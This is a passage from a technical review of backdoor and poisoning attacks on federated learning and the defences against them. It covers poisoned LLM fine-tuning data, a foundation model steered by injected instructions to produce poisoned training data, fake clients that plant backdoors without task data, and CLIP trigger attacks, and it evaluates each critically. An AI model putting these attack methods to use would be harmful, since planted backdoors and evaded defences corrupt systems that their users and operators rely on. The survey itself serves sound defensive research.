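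The published experiments suggest that spreading the poison across more clients works better, although none reproduces the example. In the study by Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2 percent poison at every client gave an attack success rate above 70 percent, while 10 percent at four of ten clients gave a rate above 60 percent. Spreading the poison therefore did at least roughly as well with half as much in total. They also found that each client needs a smaller share of poison for a 60 percent success rate as more clients are affected. This doesn't show that spreading helps, because the share per client would fall even if only the total mattered. A direct test would hold the total fixed and vary the number of affected clients. The example's total of 0.5 percent is also well below 2 percent, the lowest total among their successful attacks, so neither arrangement would necessarily work.

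Results from centralised training could suggest that 500 poisoned examples are more than enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for larger models. At every size, 250 poisoned documents, but not 100, were enough to implant a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training text. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

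This rule may not carry over to federated learning. In centralised training, an example's weight in a gradient step depends on the batch size, not the size of the dataset, so adding clean data adds steps without making the poisoned steps smaller. In FedAvg with full participation, however, adding 100 clean clients to the original 100 would halve the weight of every affected client's update.

Souly and colleagues also found that a model needed more poisoned examples when many of them appeared in the same step. They suggest that the attack depends on the number of successive steps that contain poison. If they are right, putting all 500 examples in one client wastes some of them, because many would share a step. But the ten clients of the spread arrangement train in parallel, so their poisoned steps do not follow one another either, at least within a round. In Souly and colleagues' experiments,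 further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, so poisoning a single client is less likely to work if the server rarely selects it.

Which arrangement an outsider can achieve depends on the application. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) considers a spam filter that phones train together. It argues that an attacker can send deceptive messages to some phones but cannot stop their owners from receiving other messages and labelling them correctly. The realistic case is therefore that only part of each phone's data is poisoned. A company that buys one large dataset from a careless vendor could more easily end up with half its data poisoned. If that dataset makes the company the largest client, FedAvg gives its update the most weight. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting how much data each client may contribute was an effective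 defence against untargeted data poisoning.

### Finding the poisoned examples

Rejecting whole updates is a poor defence when most clients hold some poisoned data. The clients are all honest, so there are no dishonest ones to exclude, and rejecting an update also wastes the clean data that contributed to it. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead helps clients find and remove the poisoned examples before training begins.

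A client that searches its own data alone can miss many poisoned examples. GraCeFul, an existing method for centralised training, found only 47 to 79 percent of them when tested separately at ten clients whose data were 10 percent poisoned. Each client had too few examples to tell poisoned from clean ones reliably. The backdoor survived, with success rates between 22 and 92 percent.

ProtegoFed, like GraCeFul, looks for poisoned examples by the recognisable traces they leave in the gradients. A backdoor maps many different questions to one output, which is a simpler rule than giving each question its own answer, and networks tend to learn simple rules quickly. For each example $i$, client $k$ computes the gradient of the loss with respect to one small LoRA matrix. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the gradient as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies, to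 get a list of features $f_k^i$.

The client groups its examples by these features. If the groups are not clearly separate, it treats all its data as clean. Otherwise it assumes for the moment that the largest group, $G_k$, is clean, and sends the server the group's average:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|G_k|}\sum_{i\in G_k} f_k^i$$

This assumption fails at a client whose data is mostly poisoned, because its largest group consists of poisoned examples. The server corrects such errors by grouping the averages from all clients and sending back the average of the largest group, $c_g$. Each client adds $c_g$ to its own features as if it were another example, groups everything again, and trains only on the examples in the same group as $c_g$.

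Suppose clean examples form the largest group at 21 of 25 clients, and poisoned examples form the largest group at the other four. The 21 clean averages should lie close together, so the server ignores the other four averages. Those four clients then receive a clean reference point and can tell that their largest group is the poisoned one.

An attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from individual gradients. Here, the server sees one average per client instead. The team argues that this protects privacy because the average does not correspond to any real example. The argument is reasonable but informal, and a formal privacy guarantee would require more than averaging.

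### How well ProtegoFed works

The main experiments used four question-answering datasets. Each was divided among 25 clients, and 10 percent of every client's data was poisoned. Three of the datasets had 5,000 training examples each, so each client held 200, about 20 of them poisoned. The poisoning methods used meaningless strings, a fixed sentence, a combination of triggers in different parts of the input, and text rewritten in the style of the Bible. The target output was always a sentence with a malicious link.

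| Dataset | Attack success rate without defence | With GraCeFul | With ProtegoFed | Poisoned examples that ProtegoFed found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 21.5–98.1% | 30.3–79.7% | 0% | 92–100% |
| FreebaseQA | 48.0–99.9% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| CoQA | 96.8–99.8% | 1.4–93.8% | 0% | 100% |
| NQ | 99.2–99.6% | 1.1–20.3% | 0% | 99.4–100% |

Krum, FreqFed and the other server-side defences failed in most of these tests, as expected when every client is affected. Most of the exceptions involved the Bible-style trigger. On NQ, for instance, three defences reduced that attack's success rate to below 10 percent.

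ProtegoFed also removed some clean examples. In its weakest result, on WebQA with the combined trigger, the published scores imply that about a quarter of the removed examples were clean. Those clean examples made up roughly 3 percent of all the data. On data without any poison, the method reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on all four datasets. The filtering took about 13 seconds in one timing test, around 1 percent of total training time.

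The choice of LoRA matrix turned out to be important. With $B$ in the last layer, the method found every poisoned example in one WebQA test, but with $A$ in the same layer it found only 37 percent. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the random starting values of $A$. A simpler explanation follows from the LoRA formula. $B$ starts at zero, and the gradient for $A$ contains $B$ as a factor:

$$\nabla_A \ell = B^\top\,(\nabla_y \ell)\,x^\top = 0$$

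where $x$ is the input to the LoRA matrices and $y$ the layer's output. Before training, the gradient for $A$ is therefore zero for clean and poisoned examples alike and cannot distinguish them. The published scores fit this explanation, since only about 8 percent of the examples that the method flagged with $A$ were poisoned, which is no better than guessing when 10 percent of the data are.

Further tests varied the amount of poison across clients. When each client's share was random, between 0 and 40 percent, ProtegoFed still found over 98 percent of the poisoned examples and the attacks failed. When poison could dominate individual clients' data, the server's correction became essential, because clients found only about half of the poisoned examples without it and nearly all with it. These tests are weaker evidence of how ProtegoFed handles clients whose honest data differ greatly. If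 only one hospital treats rare diseases, for example, ProtegoFed might discard some of its clean questions because they are far from the common reference point.

ProtegoFed needs clean data to form the largest group among the clients' averages, and it fails when poisoned examples dominate at every client. In one test, poison made up 70 percent of the data at 60 percent of the clients, yet ProtegoFed found 98.8 percent of it. The poison came from two attackers with different triggers and outputs, each dominating 30 percent of the clients. The averages from these two sets of clients formed separate groups, so the clean group, at 40 percent of the clients, was still the largest. If one attacker had supplied all the poison, the server would probably have mistaken it for clean data.

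The team also tried an attack that makes poisoned examples look more like clean ones to the filter. ProtegoFed found only 62 percent of the poisoned examples, but the attack succeeded less than 1 percent of the time even without a defence. They argue that evading the filter conflicts with creating an effective backdoor, because an effective backdoor needs the simple pattern that makes it detectable, though one failed attempt is weak evidence for such a general claim.

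Removing poisoned examples also depends on the clients' cooperation. When 40 percent of the clients were malicious and ignored ProtegoFed's filter, the honest ones still found over 99 percent of their poisoned examples, but the malicious clients' updates brought the attack success rate back to about 40 percent. Adding FreqFed, a server-side defence that rejects the updates of a dishonest minority, reduced that rate to zero.

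### Poison that enters through the server

Some federated systems use a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data, to generate artificial training examples for the server. An earlier study, *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2024), examined what happens if an attacker compromises this model, an attack route that bypasses the clients' data.

In the system they studied, the server uses the artificial data twice. It trains the initial global model on them before the clients begin. After each round, it combines the clients' models and then trains the result on the same data again, a step called *distillation*. For an artificial example $x$ with label $y$, it minimizes

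$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(G(x),y\bigr) + (1-\alpha)\,D\bigl(G(x),\bar g(x)\bigr)$$

where $G$ is the global model, $\bar g(x)$ is the average output of the clients' models, $D$ measures the disagreement between the two outputs and $\alpha$ sets the balance. If $x$ contains a trigger and $y$ is the target class, the first term teaches the backdoor directly. The second passes on whatever the clients' models still remember of it.

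The attacker inserts malicious instructions into the server's requests to the foundation model. The instructions describe the trigger and the target class and include some examples. The foundation model then produces a partly poisoned dataset. The attacker needs no access to the clients, their data or the training procedure, but must know the classes and be able to tamper with the requests, which is much harder than posting question-answer pairs on a public forum.

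The researchers generated 10,000 artificial examples for each task and added the trigger to 20 percent of those outside the target class. They compared the result with an attack through compromised clients, which they strengthened by amplifying the malicious updates and poisoning the server's distillation data. The attack success rates on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| Clients | Class proportions | No attack | Attack through clients | Poisoned artificial data |
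|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, of which 10 train per round | Equal | 3.9% | 4.0% | 96.4% |
| 100, of which 10 train per round | Skewed | 7.6% | 8.1% | 93.5% |
| 10, all train in every round | Equal | 2.0% | 40.6% | 93.8% |
| 10, all train in every round | Skewed | 11.3% | 29.4% | 92.1% |

Clean accuracy stayed within about three percentage points of its level without an attack. On a news classification task, attacks using the poisoned artificial data succeeded in 71 to 79 percent of cases.

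The number of clients made little difference because every client received a model that already contained the backdoor, and the server trained on the poisoned data again after each round. When the researchers used poisoned data only for the initial model and clean artificial data afterwards, the success rate gradually fell to about 10 percent as clients trained on their own clean data. When they poisoned only the later distillation steps, the attack took 40 rounds to match the success rate of the full attack, which stayed above 80 percent throughout.

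Defences that look for unusual client updates offered little protection, because the clients trained on clean data and sent normal updates. Pruning neurons after training worked best but still left attack success rates above 60 percent on the image tasks. Because the server holds the artificial examples itself, it can inspect them or replace them with a fresh set before distillation, which it can't do with poisoned client data.

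## Fake clients that hold no data for the task

An attacker who registers fake clients receives the global model during training, unlike an outside data supplier. If the system trains on phones, the attacker can simulate many phones on one computer. The simulated phones hold no genuine photographs or messages, so the attacker must either train on other data or make up updates without training.

### Backdoors need a class, lower accuracy does not

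An attacker using fake clients needs to know less to ruin the model than to plant a backdoor. A classifier that guesses at random among $K$ equally common classes is wrong $(K-1)/K$ of the time, which is 75 percent for the consortium's four classes and 90 percent for ten. Many parameter settings perform this badly, and an attacker can reach one without knowing what any output means.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker must choose an output as the target class $\tau$ and train the model to predict it for triggered inputs. The attacker can see from the last layer of the consortium's model that there are four outputs, but not which one means "normal". It could still plant a backdoor that leads to the first output, but it would not know what harm this would do. A fake client probably receives the list of labels with the training software, since genuine clients need it. If it doesn't, the attacker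 can run some downloaded X-rays through the model and see which output is highest for healthy lungs.

The backdoor attacker also has to preserve clean accuracy. This seems to require examples of the task, which a fake client does not have.

### Planting a backdoor with unrelated images

Li, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *DarkFed*, first examine how many clients a backdoor attack needs. They tested two earlier attacks, whose clients held real task data, against a server that only limited the size of updates. Both attacks succeeded about 98 percent of the time when the attacker controlled 20 percent of the clients, but about 0.5 percent of the time when the attacker controlled 1 percent. *DarkFed* therefore assumes that the attacker registers enough fake clients to make up about 20 percent of the total. Many experiments use this share, and *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) keeps it for comparability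 with earlier work, but its common use does not show that it is plausible in a deployed system.

Each fake client trains a copy $w'$ of the global model $w$ on surrogate data. It leaves some of the images unchanged ($D_c$) and adds the trigger to others ($D_p$), then minimizes

$$\sum_{x\in D_c}\mathcal{L}\bigl(f_{w'}(x),\,f_w(x)\bigr)\;+\;\sum_{x\in D_p}\mathcal{L}\bigl(f_{w'}(\varphi(x)),\,\tau\bigr)$$

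This is the usual backdoor objective, except that the first sum uses the global model's own outputs instead of labels, because unrelated images have no correct label. A stop sign, for example, belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. If the global model gives it a 60 percent probability of being a truck and 30 percent of being a car, the fake client trains its copy to keep giving those probabilities.

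Before testing this objective in a federation, the researchers tested it by fine-tuning a single clean model. They used three sets of random noise and three real datasets, including GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Each pair of figures below gives clean accuracy and attack success rate.

| Surrogate data | CIFAR-10 model | CIFAR-100 model | GTSRB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.17%, 100% | 78.97%, 100% | 93.17%, 100% |
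| CIFAR-100 | 89.14%, 100% | 79.09%, 100% | 93.13%, 100% |
| GTSRB | 88.93%, 99.81% | 78.46%, 100% | 93.34%, 100% |
| Gaussian noise, wide spread | 88.90%, 98.36% | 78.06%, 96.72% | 93.08%, 99.35% |
| Uniform noise | 89.06%, 93.19% | 78.17%, 95.45% | 93.23%, 97.99% |
| Gaussian noise, narrow spread | 89.02%, 79.63% | 78.19%, 75.25% | 92.60%, 83.54% |

Replacing task data with other real images barely reduced performance. Even with noise in place of task data, clean accuracy was at most about one percentage point lower.

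The federated experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them fake, and the server selected 20 clients per round. The fake clients trained on traffic signs to attack the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, and on CIFAR-100 to attack the traffic sign model. The experiments did not pair the two CIFAR datasets because the datasets are too similar. The attack success rate came close to 100 percent within about 20 rounds on the CIFAR tasks and 10 on the traffic signs. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point on the CIFAR tasks and by one to three points on the traffic signs. In another CIFAR-10 run, the fake clients had only Gaussian noise, and the attack still succeeded nearly 90 percent of the time.

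These figures include images from the target class, which the usual attack success rate excludes, so a reported 90 percent on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 89 percent on the other classes. The 0.5 percent for the earlier attacks must come from a different count, because the unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model scores 8.77 percent with target-class images included.

### Why unrelated images are enough

Li, Wan and colleagues argue that the attack succeeds because the model learns a link between the trigger and the target label, and that this link depends little on the images that carry the trigger. The model keeps its clean accuracy, they say, because the fake clients match the global model's outputs instead of training on hard labels.

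The noise experiments support the first explanation only in part. If the images hardly mattered, all three kinds of noise should work about equally well, but success on CIFAR-10 ranged from 80 to 98 percent. The researchers suggest that the narrow Gaussian noise contains too little variety, which fits the pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is about 0.20 for the narrow noise, 0.29 for the uniform noise, and 0.43 for the wide noise if the researchers set values outside the scale to 0 or 1. Attack success rises in the same order on all three tasks.

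One possible reason is that the trigger should be the only thing the poisoned images have in common. If they are all nearly uniform grey, the model can associate the target class with the trigger on a grey background, and the trigger may then fail on a photograph. Surrogate images apparently need to vary a lot but do not have to look like the task's data.

The second explanation has weaker support. If fine-tuning changes the parameters by a small amount $\Delta$, the model's output for an image $x$ changes by roughly $J_x\Delta$, where $J_x$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Matching outputs keeps $J_x\Delta$ small for the surrogate images. This limits changes to the outputs for bird photographs only to the extent that outputs for birds and surrogate images depend on the parameters in similar ways. That is plausible for traffic signs, which also have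 edges and textures, but much less so for random noise. However, clean accuracy was about the same with noise as with traffic signs.

Part of the reason may be that fine-tuning began from a finished model, and a simple trigger may require such a small change that most predictions would survive even without the output-matching term. The researchers report no test of the attack without that term. The federated runs also began with a pretrained model close to its final accuracy, so they give little evidence about a fake client that joins in the first round, when the global model's outputs are not yet worth preserving.

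DarkFed needs no task data, but it depends heavily on the global model. The attacker starts training from $w$, computes $f_w(x)$ for every unmodified surrogate image, and uses the sequence of global models to keep its updates similar to ordinary ones. An outside data supplier can do none of this. It could offer clients noise images with the trigger and the label "normal", but a radiologist would be unlikely to mistake them for X-rays, and an honest client that trained on them would not add the output-matching term. *ShadowFPT* (2026) also uses unrelated public images, from 100 random ImageNet classes, but prepares its trigger on a frozen pretrained model, which the next section discusses.

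### Defences against DarkFed

The researchers tested DarkFed against plain averaging and four defences, including FLAME, which Hao and colleagues also used. The other three were norm clipping, which limits the size of each update; RFLBAT, which looks for outliers after reducing the updates to a few dimensions; and FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates are suspiciously alike. DarkFed evades all four by making the fake clients' updates resemble ordinary ones in size, direction and similarity to each other.

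| Defence, CIFAR-10 | Model replacement, with task data | 3DFed, with task data | DarkFed, without task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.16% | 99.85% | 99.18% |
| Norm clipping | 97.93% | 98.71% | 99.20% |
| FLAME | 9.74% | 99.89% | 98.51% |
| RFLBAT | 8.84% | 96.18% | 99.18% |
| FoolsGold | 9.77% | 98.51% | 98.52% |

The comparison shows that an attacker does not need real data, but it does not show how much real data would help, because the three attacks also differ in how they avoid defences. Measuring that would require running DarkFed itself with real CIFAR-10 images.

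DarkFed may also work with a share of fake clients below 20 percent. When 5 percent of the clients were fake and the server used FLAME, the attack success rate was still between 94 and 99.9 percent on the three tasks. With five fake clients among 100, and 20 clients selected per round, about a third of rounds contain no fake client. The experiments did not test DarkFed at 1 percent, where the earlier attacks had failed.

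Later work accepts that DarkFed defeats these kinds of checks and looks for other signs of a backdoor. Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *MARS*, include several of DarkFed's creators. They argue that the size and direction of an update have no necessary connection with a backdoor, so an attacker can imitate them. Their defence instead estimates how strongly each neuron could react to a trigger. The server has neither the trigger nor any clean images, so they use an upper bound on the reaction of neuron $k$:

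$$\text{reaction}_k \;\le\; \|f_k\|_{\text{Lip}}\;\cdot\;\prod_i \|f^{(i)}\|_{\text{Lip}}\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\varphi(x)\|_2$$

A function's Lipschitz constant, written $\|\cdot\|_{\text{Lip}}$, is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. The product covers the earlier layers, and the last factor is the average size of the trigger. Both are the same for all neurons in a layer, so the server can rank the neurons by the first factor, which it computes from the parameters alone. The server then groups the clients' models by their highest values.

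Wan and colleagues report better protection than existing defences, but their bound measures how much a neuron could react, and a neuron may have a high bound for harmless reasons. They measured how older checks fail against 3DFed, whose clients hold task data, so these results support the argument about DarkFed only indirectly.

*Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) mentions data-free backdoors among the attacks that adapt to defences. Its defence looks for clients whose models produce unusually uniform internal features, because a trigger has to work reliably on many different inputs. The server needs 64 images for this, which can come from a different distribution than the clients' data. With the defence in place, triggered inputs reached the attacker's class about 1.67 percent of the time, averaged over nine attacks and several uneven divisions of the data. This low average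 is encouraging but does not guarantee protection against each of the nine attacks.

*DOPA* (2025) goes further than DarkFed in one respect, claiming a lasting backdoor from a single malicious client "without requiring access to real client data". That wording means the attacker doesn't need other clients' data, but may still need its own data for the task.

### Pushing the model in a random direction

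For untargeted poisoning, fake clients can construct their updates directly, without even noise images. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) proposes an attack of this kind, PoisonedFL. The attacker sees every global model but has no genuine data, no access to other clients' updates and no knowledge of the server's defence. It randomly chooses whether to raise or lower each model parameter, then pushes that parameter in the same direction every round.

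A rough calculation shows why this works. Suppose the global model is close to a minimum of the average loss $f$, so the gradient is nearly zero. Let $s$ be a list of random signs, one per parameter, and let the attacker move every parameter by $a$ in the direction of its sign. The loss then becomes

$$f(w+as)\;\approx\; f(w)+\frac{a^2}{2}\,s^{\top}Hs$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Averaged over random signs, $s^{\top}Hs$ equals the sum of the diagonal entries of $H$, which is positive near a typical minimum. The attacker can therefore expect the loss to rise without knowing anything about the classes.

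After $T$ rounds with the same signs, each parameter has moved by $Ta$, and the expected increase in loss is $T^2$ times what it was after one round. If the attacker chose new signs every round, many steps would cancel, and the increase would be only $T$ times as large. Over 100 rounds, keeping the same signs therefore makes the increase 100 times what it would be with new signs every round. The calculation ignores the honest clients, who pull the model back, and it holds only for small changes.

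Xie and colleagues observed this cancellation in two earlier attacks. In MPAF, which also uses fake clients without data, more than 35 percent of the signs changed from one round to the next. In an attack by Fang and colleagues, more than 40 percent changed during roughly the last 1,500 rounds. Defences had already weakened each round's effect, and much of the remaining effect cancelled out.

Their main experiments added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones. They call this 20 percent, but it is 16.7 percent of all clients, a slightly smaller share than in DarkFed. The server selected a tenth of the clients in each round. The table gives the share of ordinary test inputs that the final model misclassified, without an attack and with PoisonedFL. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes.

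| Defence | What the server does | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Averages all updates | 34.2% → 90.0% | 8.7% → 99.3% |
| Multi-Krum | Averages only updates close to others | 34.8% → 90.0% | 11.1% → 73.6% |
| Median | Takes the median for each parameter | 34.5% → 90.0% | 16.7% → 70.5% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the extremes for each parameter | 34.7% → 90.0% | 8.4% → 53.9% |
| Norm bound | Limits the size of each update | 35.0% → 90.0% | 8.3% → 70.7% |
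| FLTrust | Compares updates with one from its own clean data | 34.8% → 88.8% | 21.5% → 67.3% |
| FLAME | Removes outliers, limits size, adds noise | 37.5% → 80.1% | 12.3% → 28.1% |
| FLCert | Trains models on groups of clients and takes a vote | 37.9% → 90.0% | 18.3% → 43.6% |
| FLDetector | Looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time | 34.5% → 90.0% | 16.7% → 99.4% |

On CIFAR-10, most models ended up no better than guessing. The damage to the Purchase models varied more, and FLAME limited it to about 16 points. With 5 percent fake clients on CIFAR-10, only Multi-Krum and FLAME still worked.

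The researchers also designed defences specifically against PoisonedFL. Two detected fake clients by the constant signs or the similarity of their updates, and worked until the attacker added enough random variation. Another reduced the total change to the model to a fixed size. This lowered the error rate, but the rate stayed high because the change was still in the wrong direction.

*XFED* (2026) found FLTrust the most consistent defence in its tests, even with 30 percent malicious clients. This does not overturn FLTrust's failure against PoisonedFL, because the attackers in *XFED* compromise genuine devices and act independently, whereas PoisonedFL's fake clients all push in one direction. FLTrust also needs a small set of trusted data, and *XFED* reports that the defence's performance depends strongly on the class proportions in that set.

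### What genuine clients' models would add

Many earlier untargeted attacks use the genuine clients' models to decide how to change the global model. Xie and colleagues asked whether fake clients could imitate those models with synthetic data. They assumed that the attacker behaved normally for 40 rounds and used the global models from those rounds to reconstruct images resembling the clients' data. Classifiers trained only on these images misclassified 9.94 percent of real MNIST digits and 24.74 percent of the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST. A fake client can thus recover some of the data it lacks from the global models it receives.

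The fake clients then trained models on the synthetic images, and the attacker used these in place of genuine ones. The table shows MNIST error rates for Min-Max, which shifts the average of the clients' updates as far as it can while staying within their normal spread.

| Defence | No attack | Min-Max with synthetic data | Min-Max with all genuine models | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.72% | 4.79% | 8.52% | 86.49% |
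| Trimmed mean | 2.14% | 5.43% | 5.66% | 88.73% |
| FLTrust | 3.43% | 3.68% | 12.56% | 88.65% |
| FLCert | 3.34% | 3.06% | 4.57% | 88.06% |

Genuine models made Min-Max more effective by up to nine points, but the choice of strategy mattered far more. Genuine models usually helped on Fashion-MNIST too. One exception was the attack by Fang and colleagues under FLCert, whose error rate was 20.80 percent with synthetic data and 18.78 percent with genuine models. The published FLTrust figures for that attack are less reliable, because the value for genuine models is identical to the FLCert value and differs from the one in the main results.

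### Making harmful images from the global model

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fabricated Flips*, also attack accuracy without data, but their fake clients do train on images. The attacker only has to know the number of classes, which it can read from the model. The researchers first tried sending random parameters, but Multi-Krum rejected over 93 percent of these updates. This result is consistent with PoisonedFL, which uses a random direction but adapts the size of the change to the global model's recent changes.

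Two variants of the attack, DFA-R and DFA-G, use the global model to design images meant to do more harm. In DFA-R, the attacker looks for images for which the model gives every class equal probability. In DFA-G, the attacker picks a class at random and trains a generator to produce images that the model does not assign to that class. In both, the fake clients label the images with a randomly chosen class and train on them.

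The loss on these examples is large, so they strongly affect the parameters. With ten classes, an image for which the model gives every class the same probability has a loss of $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$. If the model gives the assigned class a probability of 1 percent, the loss is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. An extra term in the training objective keeps the updates at a normal size.

The federation had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The clients had uneven data, and ten were selected per round. The table shows the highest accuracy that the global model reached during each attack. Min-Max had access to the honest clients' updates.

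| Dataset and undisturbed accuracy | Attack | Multi-Krum | Bulyan | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 82% | DFA-R | 52.6% | 70.8% | 21.9% | 62.0% |
| | DFA-G | 64.3% | 59.8% | 51.3% | 60.9% |
| | Min-Max | 67.3% | 56.8% | 37.8% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | DFA-R | 24.6% | 22.2% | 14.4% | 24.7% |
| | DFA-G | 24.4% | 21.7% | 12.5% | 23.8% |
| | Min-Max | 27.8% | 21.2% | 12.6% | 24.9% |
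| SVHN, 86% | DFA-R | 60.3% | 19.3% | 42.1% | 68.1% |
| | DFA-G | 26.4% | 42.7% | 41.1% | 65.1% |
| | Min-Max | 28.0% | 19.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |

Bulyan combines Multi-Krum with a trimmed mean. The data-free attacks often did as much damage as Min-Max. But the losses are measured against plain averaging without an attack, so they include any accuracy lost to the defence itself. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the median performs poorly on uneven CIFAR-10 data even without an attack.

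The same attack can also do very different amounts of damage in different experiments. Under a trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST, Min-Max lowered accuracy from 82 to 37.8 percent here, but only from about 85 to 76 percent in the experiments of Xie and colleagues. The experiment here had far fewer clients, and they split only a tenth of the usual training images, so we can learn little about the attacks themselves by comparing success rates across the two papers.

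In another test, the fake clients received real images with the randomly chosen label. The synthetic images did more damage, which the researchers take as a sign that an attacker does not need to collect data. That holds for this simple use of real images, but an attacker could use them more effectively.

Optimizing the images also mattered less on CIFAR-10 than on Fashion-MNIST. Under a trimmed mean, DFA-R removed 73 percent of the Fashion-MNIST model's accuracy with optimized images and 37 percent with images from an untrained filter. On CIFAR-10, it removed 71 percent with either kind, so nearly random images were enough there, much as noise was enough for DarkFed.

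The researchers also propose a defence, REFD, for which the server needs a reference set of real images with equal numbers from each class. It runs every client's model on them and calculates two values. The balance value $B$ is one divided by the standard deviation of the number of images assigned to each class, and the confidence value $V$ is the average of the highest class probabilities. The server rejects the models with the lowest scores, where the score is

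$$\frac{2BV}{B+V}$$

On Fashion-MNIST, REFD kept accuracy within two points of its attack-free level under DFA-G and within about ten under DFA-R. On CIFAR-10, it restored accuracy almost completely. It was weaker than other defences against Min-Max, whose updates affect balance and confidence less.

However, the published formula gives confidence very little influence on the score. If the class counts have a standard deviation of 20 images, then $B = 0.05$. Lowering $V$ from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the score only from 0.095 to 0.091, while doubling the standard deviation roughly halves it. REFD may therefore detect DFA-R mainly because the malicious models also make unbalanced predictions.

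### Fake clients supplied with altered real data

An attacker can also use compromised clients to supply the data and fake clients to increase the number of attacking clients. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. A sybil is one of several false identities that a single attacker controls. The "virtual data" are altered versions of real task images, so the attack is not data-free.

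Its aim is to make the model classify images of one class as another, such as ones as sevens, without a trigger. The compromised clients first relabel their ones as sevens and train a model $w^{\text{tar}}$ that makes the desired mistake. They then take real sevens and alter them so that ordinary training on them moves the global model $w_t$ towards $w^{\text{tar}}$. With $\nabla\ell_i$ for the gradient on altered image $i$, they minimize

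$$1-\cos\Bigl(w_t-w^{\text{tar}},\;\sum_i\nabla\ell_i\Bigr)$$

The fake clients receive the altered sevens and train on them with the label "seven". The attacker needs genuine images of both classes to prepare the altered sevens, and images of the other classes to keep the model's other predictions accurate. This is much more data than DarkFed requires, although both attacks aim at a particular class.

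By default, 20 of the 50 original clients were malicious and held real data. Each supplied five fake clients, for a total of 100 in a system with 30 honest ones. When data was spread very unevenly across clients, the final model made the mistake the attacker intended on 92.42 percent of the relevant images in MNIST, 80.43 percent in Fashion-MNIST and 63.74 percent in CIFAR-10.

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack only against weighted averaging, without any defence. Increasing the proportion of compromised clients improved the attack faster than giving each one more fake clients. They attribute this to the additional real data, which help the attacker compute a better $w^{\text{tar}}$.

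## Triggers built against a public pretrained model

An attacker that registers fake clients has to join the federation before it can examine the model. If the clients adapt a public pretrained model, the attacker can download most of the target model before joining. The clients keep the pretrained model *frozen*, meaning training never changes its parameters, and train only a small addition to it. This saves computation and communication, but it also lets an attacker work out in advance how the finished system will process an image.

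Suppose the four hospitals announce that they are adapting a particular public model. An outsider who previously knew little more than that the model was an image classifier now knows its architecture and nearly all of its parameters. The hospitals' X-rays are still secret, but the attacker has less need of them. It has an exact copy of the frozen part of the victim model, so it does not have to train a surrogate on similar data and hope the two are alike. Attacks on internal features often fail to transfer between separately trained networks because their representations differ, but here the attacker and the victim use the same representation.

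### CLIP and prompt tuning

The attacks on prompt tuning discussed here all use CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Its image encoder $f_I$ and text encoder $f_T$ each turn an input into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Training brought the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the class whose caption has the embedding most similar to the photograph's.

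*Prompt tuning* replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few vectors $P$ that training can adjust. The score of class $c$ for an image $x$ is then

$$s_c(x) = \cos\bigl(f_I(x),\, f_T(c;P)\bigr)$$

and the model predicts the class with the highest score. In *federated prompt tuning*, each client adjusts $P$ on its own images, and the server averages the results. Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025), in *SABRE-FL*, used four such vectors. With 512 numbers in each, that makes 2,048 trainable numbers, compared with more than a hundred million frozen ones. Other versions add trainable vectors to the image encoder (visual prompts) or to both encoders (joint prompts).

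### What the frozen encoder gives away

Training text prompts changes only the class embeddings. The embedding of a triggered image depends only on the image encoder, so anyone who has downloaded CLIP can compute it exactly.

This makes an ordinary trigger less useful. Suppose a grey square in the corner of an image hardly changes the image's embedding, so that $f_I(\varphi(x)) \approx f_I(x)$. The image then gets nearly the same scores with and without the square for any $P$, so poisoned prompt training cannot reliably assign the two versions to different classes. If clients trained the whole network, the encoder could learn to respond to the square. Consistent with this explanation, *ShadowFPT* reports that BadNets succeeded in only 0.27 percent of attempts on a dataset of everyday objects, averaged over nine ways of combining the clients' prompts.

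A trigger that does move the embedding is more dangerous, because the attacker can test it before training starts. Let $u$ be the embedding of a triggered image and $a_c$ that of class $c$, both scaled to length one, and let $a_c'$ be the class embedding after prompt tuning. The score of that class changes by at most the distance that its embedding has moved:

$$\bigl|u^{\top}a_c' - u^{\top}a_c\bigr| \;\le\; \|a_c'-a_c\|_2$$

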